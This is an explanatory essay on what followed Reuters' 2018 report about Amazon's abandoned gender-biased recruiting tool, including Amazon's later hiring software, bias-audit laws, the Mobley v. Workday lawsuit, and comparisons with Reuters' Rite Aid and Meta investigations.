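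The word "used" matters most because it makes an experiment sound like a system that decided people's applications. The AI Incident Database has the same problem. Its title for the case calls the tool experimental, but the entry lists an allegation that Amazon "developed and deployed" it and harmed women who applied. The entry dates the incident to 10 August 2016, which does not appear in Dastin's article. It also credits Amazon with the statement that recruiters never relied solely on the tool, as BigDATAwire had done in similar words within a week of the report. That statement came from Dastin's anonymous sources, and attributing it to Amazon turns the company's denial into a partial admission.

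Other writers date the end of the project by the news story. The technology site Tech.co wrote in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped the engine "earlier this month", when the project had ended nearly two years before. This makes it look as if bad publicity ended the project, but the team was gone long before the public heard of it. Weerts and colleagues place the tool's development in 2017, which is only slightly wrong and doesn't affect their legal argument. The worst error is in bad.technology's *Amazon AI Recruiting Tool Systematically Penalised Women's CVs for Five Years*, which says the system was in use for five years before anyone discovered the bias. Amazon began work in 2014, so five years of use would have ended after Dastin's article came out. The page blames poor monitoring after deployment, but by Dastin's account Amazon noticed the problem within about a year of starting work.

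## What did the report change, and where does it stand in Reuters' reporting on AI companies?

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, more than a year and a half before Reuters published its report, so the report did not end the project. It did not prompt Amazon's next attempt at automated screening either, since one of Dastin's sources said that a new team in Edinburgh already existed. The clearest sign of its influence on lawmaking is a mention in the sponsors' statement on a US bill that never became law. Hiring software and the law on it have changed a good deal since 2018, but little of that change can be traced to the report.

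### Amazon's later hiring software

In November 2022 the news site Recode reported on an internal Amazon paper from October 2021 about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation (AAE). ERE, a trade site for recruiters, summarised the story. AAE selected applicants whose résumés resembled those of employees who performed well. It covered certain corporate and warehouse jobs, and could send an applicant to interview without a recruiter's involvement. ERE calls the tool Reuters reported on an earlier version of AAE, but gives no evidence that the two shared code or staff.

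Learning from good employees is better than copying recruiters' past decisions, provided that Amazon judges performance fairly. But the result also depends on whom those employees are compared with, which ERE does not describe. A model that compares Amazon's good engineers with its weaker ones is unlikely to learn about gender unless performance ratings differ between men and women. If women are scarcer among the good engineers than among applicants in general, a model that compares those two groups could penalize the word "women's" even with fair ratings.

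The internal paper claimed that the model was about as precise as the manual process and "is not evidencing adverse impact". This is only partly reassuring, because the US test for adverse impact allows a fairly large gap. If AAE sent 10% of men and 8% of women straight to interview, the women's rate would be four-fifths of the men's, which is just enough to pass.

Amazon later described a tool that sounds like AAE, without naming it. In an undated article on its corporate site, Amazon says that for some types of role it uses machine learning to move candidates forward before a recruiter has read their résumés, and that recruiters review everyone else. This review would shrink the gap in the example. If recruiters passed 20% of the remaining men and 20% of the remaining women, 28% of all men and 26.4% of all women would advance, so the women's rate would be 0.94 times the men's. The gap would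 be wider if the candidates advanced by machine learning took most of the interview places, leaving recruiters few to fill.

In 2018 Amazon defended itself by saying that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It now says that software evaluates some applicants and that no recruiter needs to read their résumés first. It now defends its tools by saying that it studies each one before launch, then monitors whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race. It also says that successful candidates "tend to be more diverse" when it uses the résumé tool, but gives no figures.

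In another article, probably from late 2025 because it looks ahead to 2026, Amazon says that candidates who reach an interview with the help of its matching technology are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews. If that increase is relative and half of candidates normally succeed, 62% would succeed with the technology. Amazon doesn't give the normal success rate, the number of candidates or a breakdown by sex.

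Even if the 24% is right, it is weak evidence that the tool chooses good candidates. A tool can raise the success rate at interview by letting fewer people through, including fewer good ones. Interviewers also decide who succeeds, so a tool that had learned their prejudices would do well on this measure. Amazon would need to show how the people it hired performed, and what happened to similar candidates the tool did not favour.

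Amazon has also begun to offer hiring software to other companies. On 28 April, its cloud-computing business, AWS, announced in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) that AI agents would interview candidates by voice, give them assessments and score the results. Interviews typically last 10 to 20 minutes, and recruiters make the final decision, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*. AWS says the product draws on technology that Amazon uses to hire hundreds of thousands of workers a year.

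AWS argues that assessing everyone by the same criteria helps reduce human preconceptions. Consistency does remove differences between recruiters, but a consistent score can still be biased. For example, a program could take half a star off every résumé with the word "women's".

Connect Talent should at least be less secret than Amazon's abandoned tool. Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, told Reuters that candidates would know AI was screening them, as CGTN (2026) reported. The software also keeps a record of each interview and the reasons for its scores, which an employer could examine. But outsiders can check very little of what Amazon claims about its hiring tools, because its descriptions do not include how many men and women applied for each kind of job or how many advanced. A company with access to Connect Talent could run its own audit by submitting invented candidates,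 which no outsider could do with the abandoned tool.

### Influence on lawmaking

The sponsors of the US Algorithmic Accountability Act cited the report when they introduced the bill in April 2019. *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, gives two examples of biased algorithms: Reuters' report that Amazon had shut down a recruiting tool biased against women, and a government charge that Facebook had let advertisers discriminate in housing. The citation is evidence that the sponsors found the report useful in arguing for the bill, but not that the report gave them the idea for it.

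The bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, require companies to assess sensitive automated systems for accuracy and bias and to correct any problems found. It would have covered companies under the FTC's jurisdiction with revenue above $50 million a year, a threshold Amazon easily exceeded, as well as data brokers and firms holding data on more than a million people or devices.

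It is less clear that the bill would have changed much in this case. Amazon found the gender bias without such a law and edited the programs to correct it. A formal assessment might have forced the team to test whether the edits worked. But the sponsors' summary lists no duty to publish the assessments, so the public might still have learned of the tool only from insiders.

Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias in tech companies' algorithms* said at the time that the bill could struggle in the Republican-controlled Senate, and Congress did not pass it. When the sponsors tried again in 2023, a statement published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2023) quoted Senator Cory Booker on hiring tools that discriminate against women and minority candidates. He may have been alluding to the Amazon story, but the description fits other cases too.

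Two laws that did pass deal directly with hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the resulting duties for hiring software to 2 December 2027.

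Both laws address problems that the Amazon case illustrates, and the report was famous by the time lawmakers drafted them, so it may have had some influence. But lawmakers had plenty of other evidence and other reasons to regulate hiring software, and the fact that the report came first is not enough to credit Reuters with either law.

### Suing over a tool that applicants cannot see

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is a good test of the 2018 report's warning that applicants would find it hard to sue over hiring software they did not know about. Workday sells hiring software, and about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are its customers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful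 applications to employers that used its software.

Mobley had no direct evidence that software had rejected him. According to HR Dive, he inferred it because rejections often arrived immediately or in the middle of the night. His guess was reasonable, although an employer can also reject people instantly with a simple rule, such as screening out applicants who say they lack a required licence.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, roughly the US equivalent of indirect discrimination in EU law. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly be its customers' "agent", because they had delegated to it some of the work of advancing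 and rejecting candidates. If a vendor counts as an agent, applicants can bring one case against it instead of hundreds against employers.

In a ruling on 22 June 2026, Lin decided which of the plaintiffs' revised claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe the outcome:

| Claim or theory | Ruling |
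|---|---|
| Discrimination by sex, race and age under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Went forward, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly builds and runs the tools in California |
| Jill Hughes's federal disability claim | Went forward, including the argument that software can infer illness from gaps such as medical leave |
| FaithLinh Rowe's federal race claim as an Asian American | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
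| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the tools in its own hiring | Struck out, for the same reason |

Mobley's own federal claims, over race, age and disability, were not in dispute in June. In March, Lin had rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let the company appeal that point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs have also added a federal claim of sex discrimination, and in September they asked to represent women, among other groups, in a class action. The rulings let the plaintiffs try to prove that the software discriminated, but do not decide whether it did.

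Parts of the case closely resemble Amazon's. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have served as a proxy for race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. That is a weak answer to a claim about proxies, because a college listed as a qualification can reveal a protected trait, as the women's colleges did in the Amazon case.

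The plaintiffs have had much more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, so attorney–client privilege protected the results. They advise other companies to organise their testing the same way. If many do, the best evidence on whether hiring tools discriminate could become harder to obtain in court.

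The magistrate judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs did obtain an order for official reports on the workforce of Workday itself, which uses the same tools, but those reports don't show whom the software scored or how.

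Workday has since used this lack of evidence to argue against the plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case, and to qualify, each must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which the company argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Workday says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age to analyse and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

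Lin will hear these arguments from Workday on 9 March 2027. If she accepts them, most applicants would have to pursue their claims separately, which few could afford.

The 2018 report's warning therefore overstated how hard it would be to start a lawsuit, but it has so far been accurate about how hard it would be to prove one. Mobley could sue without seeing the software because a plaintiff needs only plausible allegations to start a case. Nearly four years later, he and the others still have no ruling on whether the software treated them unfairly. The Amazon tool would have been even harder to challenge, because people passed over in sourcing don't receive a rejection that could lead them to suspect bias.

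Applicants also have less help from the government than they did when Mobley sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, supported him earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump directed it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not prevent private lawsuits, but enforcement now depends more on them.

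### Comparison with other investigations

ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, reported bias in software that scores people two years before Reuters did. In 2016 it investigated COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was later charged with new crimes. Among those who weren't charged again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. ProPublica published its data, and the company behind COMPAS used the same data to dispute the conclusion. Reuters had no scores to publish, so nobody could test its Amazon story in the same way.

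Dastin's next big investigation of this kind was about the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. He told Roush (2020), in *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition*, that he had heard the company had a facial-recognition programme, and that early conversations with sources about its suppliers led him to keep reporting. The story began with people who knew about the system, much as the Amazon one had, but Dastin had more evidence to show this time because reporters could also go and look for the cameras.

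Reuters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020, and found facial-recognition systems in 33, according to Gizmodo Australia. Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have them as stores in richer ones. Dastin, quoted in beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*, wrote that Rite Aid had installed the technology in 200 stores nationwide over about eight years. Rite Aid told Reuters that it had stopped using the software after receiving the findings. Fortune (2023) credited the investigation with triggering that decision, and the timing strongly supports this.

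Official action took over three years. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) announced a settlement that barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that the system had falsely tagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. According to its complaint, employees acted on alerts by searching people, calling the police or accusing them in front of family and friends. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and called the programme a pilot in a limited number of stores, though 200 stores was about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 it had in 2023. The company also told The Record that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began. This timing is consistent with the Reuters story having prompted the investigation, but does not establish that it did.

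In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's AI chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and cited the report. In September the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. That order is less directly linked to the Reuters report, since the FTC was looking at the whole industry and other cases had already raised concern.

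| | Amazon (2018) | Rite Aid (2020) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Five anonymous sources | Store visits, along with sources | An internal document |
| Status when Reuters investigated | Abandoned by the start of 2017 | In use | Rules in force |
| Company's response | Denied that recruiters had evaluated anyone with the tool | Said it had stopped using the software | Confirmed the document and removed passages |
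| Official action afterwards | A mention in support of a bill | FTC settlement with a five-year ban | A senator's inquiry and FTC orders to seven companies |

Of Reuters' reports on Amazon, Rite Aid and Meta, the Amazon report has the weakest evidence, although the company never denied the bias. It also had the least immediate effect, mainly because Amazon had already abandoned the tool. Rite Aid and Meta could each change something that was still affecting people, and regulators could ask who had been harmed. Reuters' sources on Amazon described a failed experiment and did not identify any woman who lost a job because of it.
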